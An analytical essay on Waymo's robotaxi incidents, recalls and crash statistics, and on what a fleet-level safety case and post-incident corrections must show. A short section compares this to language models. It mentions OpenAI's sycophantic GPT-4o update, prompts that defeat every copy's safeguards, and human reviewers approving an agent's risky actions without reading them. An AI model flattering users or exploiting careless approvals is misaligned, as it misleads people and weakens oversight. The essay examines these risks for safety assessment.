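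All of this suggests that the fleet needs a safety case as well as the car. Smith makes the same point about clearing the jams. Photographs showed Waymo cars blocking other Waymo cars, and a company may struggle to untangle them if its system treats each car as independent. If three cars are stuck in a line and the front one asks for help last, agents who answer requests in the order they arrive will tell the two cars behind to go before either has room to move. An agent who could see the whole line would start at the front.

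### Waymo's reply and its changes

Waymo argues that the event was extraordinary. The city's emergency department had advised residents to stay at home, and Waymo says the scale of the outage and the number of failed signals were the main causes of the gridlock. It also says its cars handled the vast majority of dark signals successfully. These are fair points about the cars' driving. But Waymo also told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for it to address in those proceedings, which is hard to accept after a 40-minute ambulance delay. At the March hearing, a Waymo manager took "full responsibility" for the gaps in communication that evening.

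Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there don't need to ask an agent before crossing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Marking a blackout is a better remedy than hiring more agents because it removes most of the requests. In the earlier example, cutting 66 requests a minute by nine-tenths would leave about seven, far below the agents' capacity.

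The change also removes a precaution, so Waymo needs good evidence that its cars can cross dark junctions without confirmation. Even if no car had asked for confirmation in the 7,000 crossings and none of the crossings had led to a crash, they would show only that the crash rate was below about 1 in 2,300 crossings, at 95% confidence.

The two incidents also seem to call for opposite remedies. Cruise's car should have waited to hear from a person before moving, while Waymo's cars caused trouble by waiting. A rule like "if in doubt, ask and wait" would have prevented the dragging but not the jam, and "clear the road as soon as possible" would have done the opposite. Waiting makes most sense when a wrong move could be fatal and few cars are likely to ask for help at the same time, as after a collision with a pedestrian. It makes much less sense when hundreds of traffic signals go dark, because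 many cars may then ask at once.

### Proof for an earthquake

Koopman thinks regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," Koopman told Reuters, in a story Insurance Journal published as *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. Cummings also wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

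An earthquake would be a much harder test of Waymo's remedy, which depends on the blackout message reaching the cars. The earthquake could cut mobile networks and power together and also block roads. No test can reproduce every earthquake, but a company could assume that no remote help is available and show that its cars would still leave the main routes passable. Engineers could check this by disconnecting test cars in different parts of the city and recording where they stop. SFMTA asks for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and for joint exercises with the city, including some on the road. The exercises would also test how people respond.

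A car that is stable and stopped in the middle of a junction can still meet the definition of a minimal risk condition. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard for the stop. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't should arguably count as Level 3, even if its maker calls it Level 4. A minimum standard would make the fallback argument harder to make and more informative to an assessor.

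Two later events had different shared causes. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge and blocked traffic. Telling cars about dark signals would not have helped. A car low on charge can't move out of the way even with a perfect connection to an agent, so a fleet's safety case must also cover how much charge its cars keep in reserve before a big public event.

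On 18 November, a storm flooded streets in the same city. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Taking cars off the road beforehand is a fleet-wide fallback that probably reduced the number that got stuck, but it depends on a forecast, and nobody can forecast the hour of an earthquake.

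### Many copies of one language model

Language models have a similar problem, because millions of people may use copies of the same model. A prompt that defeats one copy's safeguards can defeat every copy's, and a bad update can reach all users at once, as with OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

The parallel has limits, because one user's conversation doesn't block another's the way a stopped car blocks the one behind it. A developer that hosts the model can also withdraw a bad version from everyone, and this fallback doesn't depend on any single copy to trigger it.

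A fallback that asks a person for help can fail if the rare event produces more requests than the staff can handle. Suppose a company's model handles ten million conversations a day and passes one in 100,000, or 100 a day, to staff. If a natural disaster leads many users to ask for urgent help in the same week, the share might rise to one in 1,000. The staff would then have 10,000 conversations a day to deal with, and most of those users would have to wait. An AI agent that needs approval for each risky action could create the same backlog. The agent can usually wait without harming anyone, but its reviewers may start approving actions without reading them properly. An assessor should ask how many requests the reviewers can handle in an hour, and what the system does when more arrive.

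## Do corrections after an incident close the gap?

Waymo changed its procedures after the San Francisco power cut, but only another large outage will show whether the changes work. School buses and closed freeway lanes provide a quicker test, because a large fleet meets them often. In both cases, Waymo reported a remedy to the regulator, and its cars later made the same kind of mistake.

### School buses

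Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces its cars' failures to a software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and a car waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the red lights were still flashing. According to Waymo, the feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

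On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded what the company later identified as the first known case. A car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a video from Atlanta that showed a car come out of a side street, cross in front of a stopped bus and pass its extended stop arm. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

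Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known case and the correction.

Meanwhile, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when buses usually pick up and drop off pupils. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo would do so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to stop, according to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. On 10 December, it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

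### A wrong answer from a remote agent

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied.

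The December remedy was meant to stop the software from putting the bus's progress ahead of staying stopped. It may have worked as intended that morning, since the car stopped and asked for help. But the car then relied on a wrong answer, a problem the remedy did not address. The incident is consistent with a claim by Waymo that it has corrected the priority rule, but it would contradict a claim that its cars stay stopped for school buses, which is the claim parents need to be true.

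Better training for agents would help, but it can't remove the problem. Suppose Waymo's cars ask 1,000 such questions on a school day and agents answer 99.9% of them correctly. One car a day would still get a wrong answer. A safer design would keep the car stopped until its own sensors also show that the signals are off or a second agent agrees. Cars would sometimes wait needlessly, but that matters much less than the danger to a child crossing the road.

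### What the regulators had concluded by the end of 2026

The NTSB's March 2026 account did not determine the cause of the January incident. Koopman expected a final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began, or 2027 at the earliest.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the company's software fix for school bus incidents was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo completed the update. The query is not a finding against the company. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA has not disclosed the total number of incidents.

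The missing total matters because the remedy could have had an effect even if most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or 18 million miles, while the fleet drove nearly 200 million miles in the year after the update. Suppose there were 40 incidents before the update and 60 after it. The rate would then have fallen by 86%, from about 2.2 to 0.3 per million miles. The update would have prevented most incidents, but far from all of them.

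Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). The 12 citations in autumn 2025 came over about seven weeks, or roughly 1.7 a week. By the exposure formula, about 18 weeks of school without a citation would show at 95% confidence that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that or less. April to early November 2026 included about 20 weeks of school, which is enough to meet that threshold, so later changes may have succeeded where the first update did not.

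However, a citation requires somebody to record the violation. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see a robotaxi pass a bus. The first case in Waymo's chronology led to no citation. To support its claim, Waymo could publish how many stopped school buses its cars have met since March and how many they passed.

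### Closed freeway lanes

The second sequence began in Phoenix. One Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs marking freeway ramps as closed and into planned construction zones, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

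On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The next day, the company restricted freeway driving again. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software to recognise construction zones better, rank these zones higher among hazards and slow the car when it might be inside one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and every car had the new software by 29 June.

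Eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to such lanes, according to the recall notice reported by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that construction crews had closed with cones. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates an incident with three cars near Burlingame to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places it in the following week, which fits the recall notice. If KQED is right, the three cars entered the lanes after the update, which is evidence that the update did not fully work.

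California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, saying its cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. It also cited a car that appeared to be trying to pass a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. The DMV noted that these incidents happened after restrictions and corrections had been made in response to the May entries. Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in all its markets.

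The company tried three times to correct the problem, in April, June and November, and cars entered closed lanes after each attempt. The April measures focused on planned closures that could be mapped, but in May the cars drove between cones. The measures could have completely solved the Phoenix problem without preventing the May entries.

The recalls list 24 entries, 15 of which occurred on just three days. The tow-truck collisions in Phoenix also clustered, on a smaller scale. Such clustering makes quiet periods less reassuring, since a fleet can go weeks without an entry simply because its routes had few difficult closures.

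### The list of recalls

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals. Press reports differ on how many vehicles were recalled. Rivers gives 4,488 for each recall, and 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report based on NHTSA's data, gives the same number for the hand-signal recall. The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871. That is the number in the June filing, so the report probably repeated an old figure.

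Waymo filed at least five recalls in the year to November 2026:

| Filed | Vehicles | What the car did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on before a school bus had turned off its signals | Software update, now under review by NHTSA |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for deep water on faster roads | Interim limits on driving, with a final remedy in development at the time of filing |
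| 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Software update, finished on 29 June |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving for now, and no final remedy |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Stopped for police hand signals but didn't stay stopped | Software update, made before the filing |

Earlier recalls include the one that followed the tow-truck collisions and the one in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covered 1,212 vehicles.

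A company that files a recall for every defect it finds will have a longer list than one that keeps quiet, so a long list doesn't prove that a car is bad. Waymo calls its recalls "standard steps" in refining its technology. The resemblance between the recalls is more worrying. In the school-bus and hand-signal recalls, filed 11 months apart, the car stopped correctly and then moved off too soon. The causes may be unrelated, but an assessor should ask whether Waymo, after correcting the behaviour around buses, checked every situation in which a car has to wait for permission.

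### Waymo's crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo's safety record is good by ordinary measures. Potter reports the company's claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. The cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025. If their weekly mileage has not fallen since, they had driven at least 320 million miles by the end of November 2026.

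The precision of an estimate like a 95% reduction in serious crashes depends on the number of crashes behind it. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had five. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 88% to 98%. Even the lower end would be a very large improvement. A comparison of deaths would be much less precise, because human drivers would cause only about 3.5 deaths in 320 million miles.

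The choice of benchmark adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out. Crash rates differ between city streets and freeways, so the human figure has to come from similar roads. People also leave many minor crashes unreported, while Waymo's cars record everything, so minor crashes are harder to compare than serious ones. Waymo calculated the 95% and 82% figures itself, and it has an interest in which benchmark is used. But only an enormous error in the benchmark could turn a 95% reduction into no reduction.

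In an independent "back-of-the-envelope analysis", Koopman estimated that Waymo's record of traffic violations at school buses was much worse than that of human drivers, perhaps ten times worse. The estimate is rough and covers violations, not injuries. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, as the scene in Austin showed. Still, nothing in Waymo's overall crash record contradicts the estimate.

### How a safe average can hide a weakness

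Suppose again that human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance, and that on average 0.1 of these would involve a car passing a school bus. A robotaxi has five serious crashes over the same distance. If it is ten times as dangerous as a human driver around buses, one of those five crashes involves a bus, yet the robotaxi still has 95% fewer serious crashes in total. The overall crash rate puts a limit on total harm, but it is almost no evidence of how well the car does something it needs to do only once in many thousands of miles.

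No collision or injury followed any of the 11 entries into closed lanes in October and November. By the exposure formula, this rules out only a collision rate above about one in four entries. Several of the entries came on the same day, so they provide less evidence than 11 independent ones would.

Koopman also concludes that if the cars' behaviour around buses was new in autumn 2025, then different software had driven the earlier miles, and safety on those miles didn't predict what would happen on later ones. Waymo's recall report confirms that the behaviour was new, dating it to the August release. The 100 million miles that the fleet had passed in July were therefore no evidence about how the updated cars would behave around a school bus, though they remained good evidence about skills that the update didn't change.

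A company can usually keep the better average safety of automated cars and still avoid the rare situations where they do worse. A reader of Koopman's article asked whether doing worse in those few situations is acceptable if the cars are much safer overall and deaths fall sharply. It would be if the only choice were to accept both or neither. But if school buses in Austin are out for four hours on each of 180 school days, Waymo could avoid them by staying off the road for about 8% of the year's hours, although those hours would be busy ones. Koopman suggests smaller measures as well, such as putting safety drivers in the cars at those times or using bus-tracking apps to keep away from the buses.

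ISO 21448 also rejects the trade, since a good average doesn't excuse an unreasonable risk in a known scenario. Waymo's record can justify accepting hazards that nobody has found, but once the company knew that its cars were passing school buses, it had to address that risk specifically.

### What a correction has to show

Engineers can most easily show that the reported case won't happen again. They can replay the recording, check that the vehicle stays stopped with the new software, and vary the details. Waymo reports that it validated its school-bus update before installing it, and there is no reason to doubt that it handled the cases it was built for.

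Next, the company has to show that it has corrected the whole class of failure, and whether it has done so depends on how it defines the class. The December 2025 class could be defined by its cause, as a car driving on because its software judged that it was blocking the bus, or by the behaviour, as a car passing a bus whose signals are active. The January incident fits only the second definition. An analysis under ISO 21448, which starts from the behaviour, should have identified a wrong answer from a remote agent as a possible cause, because the cars were already sending agents questions about buses.

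Tests of the class should include cases that the engineers didn't use when they wrote the correction. For closed lanes, one team could develop the software with recordings from Phoenix and another could test it with closures in the Bay Area. If the software handles only the Phoenix closures, the company will find out before its cars encounter others.

The hardest part is showing that the correction has broken nothing else. Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone updates both changed what the software prioritizes. A car that no longer moves aside for a bus might also fail to move aside for an ambulance, and a car that ranks construction zones above other hazards might respond less well to debris in its lane. Engineers therefore need to test the situations that the old priorities were meant to handle. The school-bus failures began with an update meant to improve something else.

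Sometimes a company can avoid this problem by going back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Waymo might have been able to do the same in October 2025, since it believed that its cars had behaved properly around buses before the August release. That would have undone the release's improvements and brought back any faults it had fixed, but the older software had already driven for months, unlike the new hotfix. Going back wouldn't have helped with closed freeway lanes, because the June recall covers software from as early as March 2022.

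Restricting where the cars drive has been the most dependable correction in both sequences, because a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. Deciding when to lift the restriction is harder. In June Waymo decided for itself that its cars were ready, but this time the DMV will decide for California. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, so another update aimed only at cones shouldn't be enough.

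The DMV has not said how much proof it wants. If the limit were one wrong entry per 1,000 closures, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 closures in a row without wrongly entering one to show, at 95% confidence, that they were within the limit. Potter reports that the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. If 100 of these cars each encountered one closure a night, they would reach 3,000 in a month, though the total would count only if the software stayed the same and the closures were as varied as those the fleet will encounter.
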